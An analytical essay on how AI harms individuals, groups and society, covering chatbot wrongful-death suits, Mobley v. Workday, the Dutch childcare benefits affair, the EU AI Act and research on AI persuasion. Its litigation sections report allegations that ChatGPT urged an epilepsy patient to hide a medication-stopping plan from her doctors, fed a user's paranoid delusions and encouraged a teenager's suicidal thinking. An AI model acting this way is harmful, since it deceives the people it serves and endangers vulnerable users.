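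Whether a chatbot is a product is an open question, and it matters because a maker can be liable for a defective product without having been careless. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI has told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT can't be considered a product. Lawyers also disagree about what the Garcia court decided. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open after that case, while National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court treated the chatbot as a product. They disagree because the judge's order of May 2025 treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed, a distinction that is hard to draw when a conversation goes wrong.

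### From a small rate to a large number

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The three groups can overlap.

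These look like tiny numbers, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

The figure for psychosis or mania is 560,000. The UN panel now estimates that over a billion people use any conversational AI each week. If OpenAI's rate for suicidal planning applied to all of them, which nobody has shown, at least 1.5 million people a week would show signs of it while talking to a chatbot.

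Rare events are hard to count, as OpenAI itself warned. If its detection software wrongly flagged just one untroubled user in every thousand, a very low error rate, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms a week, two-thirds of the total. The software could also miss people who are in danger. Outsiders can't tell which kind of error is more common without access to the conversations.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. It found a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in roughly one in 1,300 conversations. This rate can't be compared with OpenAI's rate per user, because it counts conversations and concerns the chatbot's influence more than the user's state of mind.

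None of these figures measures harm done by chatbots. About one American adult in 20 reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, and people in distress will bring it up with whatever they talk to. OpenAI's 1.2 million therefore includes people the chatbot made worse, people it helped, and people for whom it made no difference. The number is still a good reason to care a great deal about how a chatbot responds in a crisis.

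### Why one case is hard to prove

With so many users, some suicides will coincide with chatbot use by chance. More than 720,000 people a year die by suicide worldwide, about nine in every 100,000. At that rate, around 70,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. (Users are younger and richer than the world as a whole, so the true figure may differ a good deal.) If chatbots raised the rate by 5%, there would be 3,500 additional deaths a year, a catastrophic toll for any consumer product. Yet only about one in 21 of the deaths among users would be additional, and no one could tell from the total which ones. A 5% fall in the rate would be just as hard to see, and the people saved would not know that chatbots had saved them.

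Plaintiffs therefore need evidence about the particular person, and in these cases they have a word-for-word record of the chats, which is unusual. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI wanted to keep the shooter's chats under seal. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused, except for one person's name and passages with practical instructions for making weapons, as Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports. OpenAI had closed the shooter's account in June 2025 over violent content, but judged that the risk was not imminent and credible enough to call the police. The shooter later opened a second account.

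The usual legal test of causation depends on what the person would have done without the chatbot. Chat logs can't establish that, though they can show what the chatbot wrote and what its maker could have known. In the Raine case, OpenAI disputed causation, arguing that, to the extent anything could be called a cause, Adam Raine's own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death.

The size of the gap depends on how many human decisions lie between the chatbot and the injury. The case of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, involves relatively few. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for coming off her seizure medicine and urged her to keep the plan from her doctors. She died two days after the last dose. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached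 Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Doctors understand how stopping such a drug can kill, but a jury would still have to decide whether she would have stopped taking it without the chatbot.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon with no history of mental illness, talked with an AI for three months. The conversations began with a question about Stoicism and, his family alleges, moved on to nihilism and suicide. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, according to the family, police investigators named the conversations as a contributing factor in his death. That does not mean he would have lived without them, although courts sometimes accept a substantial contribution as a cause.

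Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT had fed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI objected to facing separate suits over the two deaths. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg let both continue because what caused her death is not necessarily the same question as what caused his. The sorting rule from the start of this section handles the case well, since it counts two individual harms to two identifiable people from one set of conversations.

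### Victims who agreed and victims who never find out

Wan wanted to come off her medicine, and by her parents' own account she refused a blood test that could have exposed the plan. Any consent she gave matters differently under Feinberg's two definitions of harm. The narrower definition counts only wrongful setbacks, and real consent removes the wrong, so a boxer who agreed to fight is not wronged by a broken nose. On the wider definition, her death is a harm whatever she agreed to, and consent affects only who is responsible for it. The argument from consent looks weak here even on the narrower definition, because agreeing to a lower dose does not amount to agreeing to die, and agreement based on bad medical advice counts for little.

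Consent is even more difficult when the user is a child. OpenAI allows users as young as 13 if a parent agrees. In its complaint, Oregon accuses the company of often failing to check that a parent has agreed, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

A person's consent covers only that person. Suzanne Adams did not consent, and neither did James Gates, who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. Smuha similarly argues that personal data one person hands over can help a company target somebody else. In what she calls the egocentrism problem, people give up a protection for personal gain, and outsiders who might have challenged the practice on their behalf lose their grounds for doing so.

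A person can suffer individual harm without ever learning of it. Suppose that a hiring program rejects a qualified applicant because of a gap in her CV, when she was caring for her father. She gets a rejection email and assumes that somebody else was better. Her interest in having a job suffers as much as it would if she knew the reason. Anyone with the program's records could identify her as a victim, though she could not.

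Harm to a group is harder to deal with than harm to an individual when the victims don't know about it, because nobody complains, no journalist calls, and no database gets an entry. Smuha calls this the knowledge gap problem. She also describes a threshold problem, in which a victim who does find out may have lost too little to justify the cost of a lawsuit. Incident records therefore lean towards harms that somebody noticed, and a death is far more likely to be noticed than a job offer that was never made.

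### When a group is more than its members

Now suppose the program rejects carers in general, most of whom are women. Does it harm women as a group, beyond the harm to each woman it rejects?

Smuha defines collective harm as the sum of the harms to a group's members, just as the collective is the sum of its members. The members may be complete strangers who share only a skin colour. She assigns any harm beyond that sum to society as a whole. This view has the advantage that each harm belongs to someone and nobody counts it twice. It also fits the UN advisory body's decision in 2024 to drop its separate heading for groups.

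The rival view is that a group can be wronged as a group. *Group Privacy* (2017), a collection edited by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, is the best-known statement of this view as it applies to data. Privacy law protects individuals, so a company or government that removes the names from its data has usually met its legal obligations. But data without names can still reveal a lot about a group. For example, phone records can show that people from one ethnic minority are gathering in a particular town, which is enough information for a hostile militia to attack them. Floridi compares most of us to sardines. Fishermen try to catch the shoal, not any particular sardine, so anyone who wants to protect the sardines has to protect the shoal.

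A dispute that predates the present wave of AI shows how research on some members of a group can harm the others. Members of the Havasupai, a small Native American tribe in Arizona, gave blood for what they understood to be research on diabetes. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. The schizophrenia and inbreeding studies risked stigmatising every member, including those who had never given blood, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. Arizona State University settled in 2010, paying $700,000 to 41 members and returning the samples.

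A defender of the sum view can easily explain the stigma, because members who gave no blood still have reputations and so belong in the sum. The origin story is harder to explain this way. Members shared an interest in the history that the tribe tells about itself, and it is odd to describe that as several hundred separate interests that happen to coincide. For groups with a common life, such as tribes, congregations and language communities, the second view seems right.

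The idea that a group can be harmed as a group is less convincing for people who merely share a trait. Women have no council that could consent to research or sue over it, and many would object to anyone who claimed to speak for all of them. Yet even here, adding up the harms to individuals leaves something out. A program that wrongly rejects 90 women for jobs does the same total harm to those rejected as one that wrongly rejects 90 people picked at random, but it also gives other women a reason not to apply and confirms the prejudice of a manager who sees few women in the office. These effects can be added to the sum as further individual harms, but the sum then becomes nearly impossible to calculate. In practice, the pattern is a fact about the group, and somebody has to look at the group to find it.

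### Groups that exist only inside an algorithm

People can check whether a group is being harmed only if they know which group to check. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), by the Oxford legal scholar Sandra Wachter, examines cases where nobody knows. Machine learning sorts people by whatever predicts the outcome, which may be owning a dog, using a certain web browser or scrolling quickly through a page. Some of these groups have everyday names, but others are defined by combinations of hundreds of signals that have no name, and their members can't know that they belong.

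Discrimination law covers a list of protected characteristics, such as race, sex, age, religion and disability. If a bank refuses loans to users of one browser, and browser choice stands in for race, a lawyer can bring a race discrimination claim. But if browser choice doesn't track any protected characteristic, the bank has probably broken no discrimination law in Europe or North America.

Lenders and insurers have always sorted people, and the law permits most of it because losing out for being a bad driver isn't an injustice, so perhaps the law shouldn't have to protect groups created by algorithms. Wachter's reply depends on why the law protects some characteristics and not others. One common explanation is that people can't change them, or shouldn't have to. She argues that algorithmic groups are also unchangeable in effect, which she calls artificial immutability, because nobody can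 leave a group that is invisible, vague and liable to change with the next update.

The argument is strong for decisions that shape a life, such as jobs, loans and housing, and considerably weaker for advertisements. It also lacks a limit on which groups to protect. If every cluster in every model had the protection that race has, sorting people would be unlawful, and so would most lending. Requiring decision-makers to show that a criterion is sensibly connected to the decision might be a better remedy than a longer list of protected characteristics, and it would at least cover decisions based on a person's web browser.

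Of the two views of group harm, the one that treats it as the sum of harms to members fits algorithmic groups better. These groups have no common life, no reputation to lose and no members who recognise each other, so they are poor candidates for being wronged as groups. But no member can see the total harm, and no outsider can calculate it without the model.

### Ninety missing applicants

Arithmetic shows how a harm can be plain in a group and invisible in each of its members. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women, equally well qualified on average, apply for jobs through a screening tool. The tool passes 300 of the men and 210 of the women:

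210/1,000 ÷ 300/1,000 = 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.7

Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio of selection rates below four-fifths is evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method works against a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The tool falls below that threshold because it passed only 210 women. It would have had to pass 240 to reach four-fifths, and 300, or 90 more than it did, to pass women and men at the same rate.

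If sex had no effect on the tool's results, a gap this wide would occur by chance about once in 250,000 tries. If three of ten men and two of ten women passed, the ratio would be similar (0.67), but the gap could easily be due to chance. Evidence of bias therefore appears only when someone pools the results of many applicants.

Now take one of the 790 women whom the tool rejected. Had it treated women like men, it would still have rejected 700 of them. The chance that she is one of the missing 90 is therefore

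90 ÷ 790 ≈ 11%

A civil court normally asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, meaning a probability above 50%. The probability is far below that for her and for each of the other 789 women. Even if the court were certain that the tool had deprived 90 women of their chance, it could still have to reject the claim of each woman who sued alone with only these figures as evidence.

Even a more biased tool wouldn't make her case much easier to prove. If it had rejected all 1,000 women, 300 of them would have passed under equal treatment, so each would have a 30% chance of being a victim. When most applicants would be rejected anyway, statistics alone can't raise that chance above 50% for any individual. The chatbot cases faced the same problem, since a 5% rise in deaths would give each death less than a 5% chance of being an additional one. Unlike the families in those cases, who have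 chat logs as evidence, a rejected applicant usually has only a form email.

Ninety is also a net figure. A tool that changed the women's ranking relative to each other as well as lowering their scores could have rejected 150 who deserved to pass and passed 60 who didn't. The only way to tell would be to check the tool's scores.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability.

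Workday replied that it only supplies software and that its customers decide whom to hire. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, in the federal court in San Francisco, ruled that the company could still be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it the job of rejecting applicants. The ruling matters to many people besides Mobley because a case against the supplier can cover everyone its tools have screened, rather than the few hundred applicants that a case against one employer would have covered.

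In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action on the age claim. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and whom its tools did not recommend. Workday objected that its software had processed 1.1 billion rejections in that period, so the collective might have hundreds of millions of members. Lin rejected this objection, reasoning that a group that large would reflect how broad the alleged discrimination was, and that its size was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

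Her ruling decided who may be invited to join the collective. It did not decide whether the software discriminates, and Workday could still ask for the collective to be broken up once both sides had exchanged evidence. Members also have to opt in, which is a problem because most of them don't know that an algorithm turned them down. The invitations partly solve this problem, since recipients learn that they may have had something to complain about.

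### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

For well over a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters for mistakes in their childcare benefit claims, or for no mistake at all. It often demanded the whole benefit back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Families lost homes and marriages. A parliamentary committee called it an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

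Software helped select the victims. The tax authority used a self-learning risk model to pick out claims for inspection, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found this discriminatory in 2020. It also found that in 2018 the tax authority still held records of the dual nationality of 1.4 million people, four years after it should have deleted them. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

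Official counts of victims are far larger. By 2025, nearly 70,000 parents had asked for compensation, and the state had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. The model was only one cause. It sent claims to human officials, who presumed guilt, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019.

The affair involved every kind of harm discussed so far. A mother who lost her home suffered individual harm. Non-Dutch parents suffered a group harm that discrimination law recognises. The model also used income, and most discrimination laws don't protect poor parents as a group. A version of the model without nationality might therefore have been lawful and still have harmed the poorest parents most.

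According to Statistics Netherlands, authorities had placed more than 2,000 children of affected parents outside their homes since 2015. When the agency compared these families with similar ones in 2022, it found no sign that the affair itself had made such measures more likely. This finding is an average, so it can't rule out that debt led to a child's removal in a particular family, just as the figure of 90 missing applicants can't be used to identify the women involved.

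The Dutch state eventually avoided the problem by offering every recognised victim a flat €30,000, without making them prove what they had lost. Parents who had lost more could ask for an individual assessment, and those assessments have dragged on for years.

### Suing together

Aggregate litigation applies the same idea in court by letting many claims go forward together, as a class action, a collective action or a set of coordinated cases. In the screening example, if passing the screen was worth $5,000, the 90 missing women lost $450,000 in total. That is enough to pay for experts to examine the tool, whereas no single woman would spend $50,000 on an 11% chance of recovering $5,000.

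Acting together can also change what each person has to prove. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that once plaintiffs have shown a pattern of deliberate discrimination, the employer must show that it rejected a particular applicant for lawful reasons. The applicant then no longer has to prove that she was among the 11% harmed by the discrimination. For unintended discrimination, a court might instead divide the $450,000 among all 790 women, about $570 each. That overpays 700 of them and badly underpays 90, but the company pays for the damage it did, whereas it would pay nothing if none of them sued.

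AI makes some of these cases easier to bring. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million women because thousands of local managers had made the pay and promotion decisions without a common policy. If one program had made those decisions, the women would have had a common practice to challenge. But employers configure hiring software in different ways, and Workday will probably use that in its defense.

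Harm from chatbots is harder to prove for a whole group at once, because every user gets a different conversation. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that the California cases went to one judge because they share questions of law and fact. Those questions presumably include how OpenAI designed and tested GPT-4o, and the plaintiffs can gather that evidence once and use it in every case. But the lawsuits remain separate, and each family will have to establish from their own chat logs whether the chatbot caused their relative's death.

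A state can sue an AI company without identifying anyone who was harmed. Oregon is seeking at least $2.035 billion from OpenAI, and KLCC reports that the state's attorney general said in an interview that no specific incident in Oregon lay behind the suit. The state's main claim is that OpenAI misled parents about safety, and a misleading statement breaks consumer law whether or not anyone can trace an injury to it. A win would therefore establish very little about who was hurt.

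Private suits have become more important since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of unintended discrimination, the kind a screening tool is most likely to cause. Applicants can still sue over it themselves, but Wachter's browser users can't, however many of them join, because no law would treat their identical shortfall of 90 people as discrimination.

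## Harm to society as a whole

Societal harm is a setback to an interest that a whole society shares. Suppose judges start signing rulings that come from software they don't understand. Some defendants will get the wrong sentence, but everyone else who relies on honest courts loses something too, including people who never go to court. Class actions and flat-rate compensation, which help when many people have each lost something, help much less with this kind of harm.

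In her 2021 paper, Smuha argues that this is a separate kind of harm and that it needs remedies of its own. Her argument has four premises:

1. Society has interests of its own, including equality, democracy and the rule of law.
2. Those interests are more than the sum of individual interests.
3. AI systems can set them back.
4. Remedies that depend on an injured individual don't protect them.

She uses a biased facial recognition system to show that one system can cause all three kinds of harm she distinguishes. Suppose a police force installs cameras whose software mistakes people of colour for wanted suspects more often than it does white people. If officers stop a man because of a false match, he suffers individual harm. The people of colour who walk past the cameras suffer collective harm, her term for group harm. Everyone, including white residents, suffers societal harm, because they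 all have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens as equals.

Her less familiar example comes from public administration, where an official who signs a benefit decision is supposed to answer for its legality. If software proposed the decision and the official can't tell how the software reached it, nobody really answers for it. Formally the software only advises, but an official with a long backlog has a strong incentive to accept its proposals. This lack of accountability weakens the rule of law even when the decision is correct.

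### Is it more than a sum?

The second premise is the weak one. An interest in living in an equal society is still an interest that each person has, so a sum of everybody's interests, and not only those of the people the cameras scanned, already includes it. Smuha partly concedes this when she writes that individuals "share a higher interest" in equal treatment. Her example proves that the harm goes beyond the people the system directly affected, which is a weaker claim than the premise.

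It is hard to see how a society could be badly off if none of its present or future members were, even if society is a thing in its own right, a view attributed to the sociologist Émile Durkheim.

A better reply comes from the theory of public goods. Economists call a good public if one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others and nobody can keep anyone else from it, as with a lighthouse. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Joseph Raz (1986) applied the idea to goods such as living in a tolerant society. He thought these goods matter only because they make people's lives better, so he would have accepted that the interest in them belongs to individuals, but he denied that any individual has a right to them. On his account, a person has a right when her interest is weighty enough on its own to put others under a duty. One person's interest in a tolerant society, however strong, is not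 enough to require millions of people to change how they live, although everyone's interests together may be.

In *Individuals, Groups, and Rights to Public Goods*, Denise Réaume (1988) added that some goods exist only because people take part in them together, so no one could enjoy a private share of them, even in principle.

The critic of the second premise can therefore be right about what societies are and still lose the legal argument. Courts mostly give remedies to individual claimants. If a biased police system damages equal citizenship, no court can work out one person's share of the loss and compensate that person alone. It can only change the system for everyone.

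The European Court of Human Rights ruled similarly in a 2024 climate case against Switzerland. It held that four older women did not count as victims individually, but that their association could sue.

That case also shows that the fourth premise doesn't hold for all law. In 2020, civil society groups and a trade union federation persuaded a Dutch court to stop SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, without having to produce a claimant who had been wrongly accused. Smuha knows of such cases but treats them as exceptions. EU data protection law, for instance, lets member states allow organisations to complain on their own initiative, but the organisation must still show that somebody's data rights were infringed.

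### Why the injured person doesn't sue

The three obstacles to redress that she identifies, which the previous section described for individual and group harm, are more serious for harm to society. For example, a voter might see a political advert that a campaign chose using her psychological profile. She doesn't know that her neighbours saw different adverts (the knowledge gap problem). If she finds out, she has lost only a minute of attention, which isn't worth a lawsuit (the threshold problem). She probably also agreed to the use of her data in return for a free quiz (the egocentrism problem). It makes sense for her not to sue, but the law treats her as the injured party, and the other voters, who may have been denied a fair election, have no claim of their own.

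Societal harm is also hard to trace to its causes, for three reasons. It usually appears late, perhaps years after an authority first used a system. It also tends to accumulate, so ten million manipulative adverts may do a lot of harm to a democracy even though one does none. By the time anybody can measure the effect, there may be no unaffected population left for comparison.

The other difficulty is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems responsible. Smuha finds it at three levels, which a hypothetical welfare system can illustrate. One company's model runs on another company's data, and the error comes from the combination. Within the city council that uses the system, a caseworker trusts the score, a manager sets the targets and a lawyer approved the contract. If 300 other councils buy the same product, each council can truthfully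 say that cancelling its own contract would change very little.

### Remedies from environmental law

Pollution harms society in the same way. A person who lives beside a dirty factory may not know or care about the damage, which also reaches other countries and people not yet born. European law therefore stopped relying only on injured neighbours to act against polluters, and Smuha borrows three of its legal mechanisms for AI.

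The first is public oversight, including an assessment of a project's environmental impact, open to public comment, before anyone approves the project. The second is monitoring by an independent body, the European Environment Agency, which publishes data on the state of the environment. The third is a set of rights from the Aarhus Convention of 1998 to get information, take part in decisions and challenge unlawful ones, all without having to prove personal harm.

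This would mean that a city thinking of buying an AI benefits system would first publish an assessment of the system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Anyone could comment, and anyone could go to court if the city skipped the assessment.

The analogy is weakest on measurement, because inspectors can't meter the rule of law as they can sulphur from a chimney. She suggests breaking it into parts, as existing rule-of-law indices do. These indices can track a country from year to year, but it would be hard to use them to attribute a decline to one piece of software. The model is also imperfect in environmental protection, where a UN committee found in 2017 that the EU itself fell short on access to justice.

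### What the EU adopted

Smuha found that the AI Act proposed by the European Commission in April 2021 included public oversight but almost nothing else from her list. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The table compares her list with the amended Act.

| Proposed remedy | In the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Public oversight and enforcement | Yes, though most providers assess their own systems |
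| Impact assessment covering democracy and the rule of law | Partly: it covers fundamental rights, for some users of high-risk systems |
| Public comment on the assessment | No |
| Independent monitoring of effects on society | Partly: expert bodies exist, but concentrate on general-purpose models |
| Public information about systems in use | Partly: a public database of high-risk systems |
| Public participation in decisions to use AI | No |
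| Action without proof of personal harm | Partly: anyone can complain to a regulator |

The right to complain is the clearest gain. The 2021 proposal gave citizens and organisations no such right. *The European Union's AI Act* (Smuha and Yeung, 2025) explains that the final Act lets any person or organisation complain if they have grounds to think someone has broken it, even if they aren't a victim. This right lets them alert a regulator, but it doesn't let them have a court review a city's decision to use AI. The Act also lets approved bodies sue on behalf of consumers, but people aren't acting as consumers when they vote or claim benefits.

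The impact assessment falls further short of the environmental model. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers. These organisations must report their results to the market surveillance authority, according to the European Commission's online text of the Act. Public authorities must also put a summary in the EU database, but nobody has to invite comments. Smuha worries that an automated template will turn the assessment into box-ticking. The Lund University legal scholar Gill-Pedro is more hopeful, arguing that EU law leaves public authorities free to carry out broader assessments than the Act requires, or to decide against using AI. A city could voluntarily adopt the whole environmental model.

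It may be some time before any city has to do even the minimum. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as welfare and policing. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A welfare system that a council buys this month could therefore run for more than three years before the requirements apply.

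The oversight depends heavily on companies checking their own work. Smuha cites a comparison of toy safety by the researchers Larson and Jordan. They found that recalls over two years were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where makers certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent testing. Recalls also depend on how hard inspectors look, so the ratio may exaggerate the difference in safety. The comparison is still evidence against self-certification, and testing whether an AI system respects rights is harder than testing whether a toy is safe.

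The Act's wording has moved some way towards covering societal harm. Its definition of systemic risk, a risk particular to the most capable general-purpose models, includes negative effects on "society as a whole". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that is easy to check but a poor measure of the model's effect on society. The list of high-risk uses now includes systems meant to influence how people vote. In 2026 the European Union gave "large societal harms" as a reason for bringing AI in the biggest online platforms under central supervision. But the two bans it added, which have applied since 2 December, cover fake intimate images of identifiable people and child sexual abuse material. These bans protect individuals from severe harm, but there is no comparable ban to protect an electorate.

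### Harm without a breach

A complaint under the Act requires a breach of the Act, but some societal harm may occur without one. The Swedish National Board of Trade's *Collective Societal Risks* (2026) is about design features that are minor and lawful individually but can change what a population sees, believes and does when millions of people meet them every day. It sorts the resulting risks into informational (what people can find out), cognitive (how they interpret it) and behavioural (what they then do).

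One of its examples is a person who lingers over a dieting video. The recommendation software treats this as interest and shows more dieting videos, then more extreme ones, while medical advice appears less often. No single video is illegal, and the software is working as designed. Product safety law covers psychological harm only when it is concrete and traceable to the product. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks to elections and public debate, but sets no threshold for acting on lawful influence. The AI Act bans manipulation only where it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. In the agency's view, no authority is clearly responsible for the combined effect.

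Smuha counts only wrongful setbacks as harm, so her definition may not cover cases where every platform and every user acts permissibly. In those cases, it isn't clear that anyone has wronged society, however bad the outcome. She could reply that some lawful designs are still wrongful. The simpler solution is to use the wide sense of harm, which doesn't require a wrong.

The National Board of Trade wants regulators to treat recommendation systems and addictive design as central risks under the existing Digital Services Act, without a new law. It also calls for assessments before release and better access to company data. It answers the objection that this would stifle innovation by arguing that medicines and food additives also need approval and those industries still innovate. The comparison is only half convincing, because a drug trial has an agreed outcome and a group that doesn't get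 the drug, while there is no agreed measure of what the agency calls cognitive autonomy.

The agency's evidence is also weaker than its claim that the existence of these effects is no longer in question. The agency relies partly on two old Facebook experiments. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012), Bond and colleagues showed users an election-day message with pictures of friends who had voted. The message raised turnout among those who saw it by about 0.4 percentage points. They estimated that it produced 340,000 extra votes, about 60,000 directly and 280,000 through its spread from person to person, nearly always between close friends. This shows how effects too small for any individual voter to notice can add up. But higher turnout is hardly a harm, and people at Facebook wrote the message. In the other experiment, from 2014, changing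 the emotional tone of people's feeds altered about one in a thousand of the words they wrote.

Newer experiments on feeds have had conflicting results. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave some 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users either the usual feed or a chronological one. After three months they found no significant difference in polarisation or political knowledge. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, moved only hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. Users' feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, roughly as much as they had changed in the United States over three years.

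Both experiments changed the feeds of a few people while everyone else kept the old ones. If the harm comes from everyone using the same systems for years, neither experiment could detect it. The National Board of Trade acknowledges in its notes that researchers still dispute the size of filter bubbles and that systematic measurement of the effects on trade is limited.

Treating lawful influence as a public danger is also risky because a regulator with the power to correct people's beliefs could damage self-government more than the feeds it regulates. The agency compares the EU with the United States, which relies mostly on lawsuits, and with China, which it rates as most able to intervene. China can intervene because the state controls what people see, which the agency calls incompatible with democratic values. Rules about design, such as a limit on endless scrolling, are safer than rules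 about which ideas become popular.

### Gains for each user, losses for all

Recommendation software may divide people by showing them different things. The opposite worry about language models, that they give everyone much the same thing, has better evidence behind it.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Six hundred readers then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Access to up to five ideas raised ratings for novelty by about 8% and for usefulness by 9%, and the writers who had scored lowest on a creativity test gained most. But stories by writers with access to AI were about 10% more similar to each other. Each writer therefore had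 a reason to accept the help, even though it left readers as a whole with less variety.

The experiment used one model that is now old. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and found that different companies' models often gave strikingly similar answers. Switching to another company's chatbot would therefore only partly restore the variety.

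A few dull stories do society no great harm, but similar losses in research might. Suppose 100 laboratories look for a treatment, each using a different method with a 2% chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Now suppose an AI tool raises each method's chance to 2.5% but leads the laboratories, in pairs, to the same 50 methods. If the two laboratories in a pair succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success is

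1 − 0.975⁵⁰ ≈ 72%

Every laboratory's own chance has gone up by a quarter, and patients are less likely to get a treatment.

Something similar may be happening on a smaller scale. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, used a language model to identify the papers that relied on AI among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier. To measure breadth, the researchers represented each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, then compared how widely equal-sized samples were spread. The AI papers were spread 4.6% less widely. Later papers that built on the same AI work were also 22% less connected to each other.

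These figures are observational, so they don't prove that AI caused the difference. Ambitious scientists in well-funded fields may be more likely both to use AI and to crowd into popular topics. Most of the papers also used older kinds of machine learning. Today's chatbots and research agents could widen the range of topics or narrow it further. Science can also narrow without getting worse, if the abandoned topics were unproductive. The study's explanation, that AI draws work towards subjects with plenty of data, is plausible and rather worrying, because the subjects with little data include many that nobody has properly studied.

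The pattern helps show which part of the second premise is right. If we add up only the interests of AI users, the total can rise even while everyone shares a loss. Counting patients and readers too would include that loss, but none of them has a contract or a complaint that would bring it to anyone's attention.

### Persuasion and the supply of facts

Elections are the usual example of a shared interest that AI could damage, and research on AI persuasion has grown quickly. The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), in which Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had much less effect than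 including many factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots before real elections. About two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was around four times the typical effect of campaign adverts in the previous two elections. In Canada and Poland, where opinions of the candidates were less fixed, the shifts were around 10 points.

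Those experiments show that chatbots can change people's minds, but researchers paid participants to talk to one, which campaigns can't easily do with a whole electorate. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes the cost of getting voters' attention. It estimates that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning.

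In a two-candidate election with 10 million voters and a result of 50.5% to 49.5%, the loser would have needed to persuade just over 50,000 of the winner's voters to switch. At those prices, that would cost $2.4 million to $3.7 million with chatbots and $5 million without. This saving would hardly transform politics, and Chen and colleagues found that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand. That could change now that so many people choose to talk to an AI every week. Campaigns have to pay to reach voters, but a company that quietly adjusted a popular chatbot's politics would already have an audience.

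AI persuasion harms society when it deceives voters, hides its sponsor, or gives one side a tool that the others can't get. A large effect on votes wouldn't by itself be a societal harm, since campaigns exist to persuade people and a chatbot that gives voters good reasons helps democracy. Researchers can't tell harmful persuasion from legitimate persuasion by measuring only how far opinions move.

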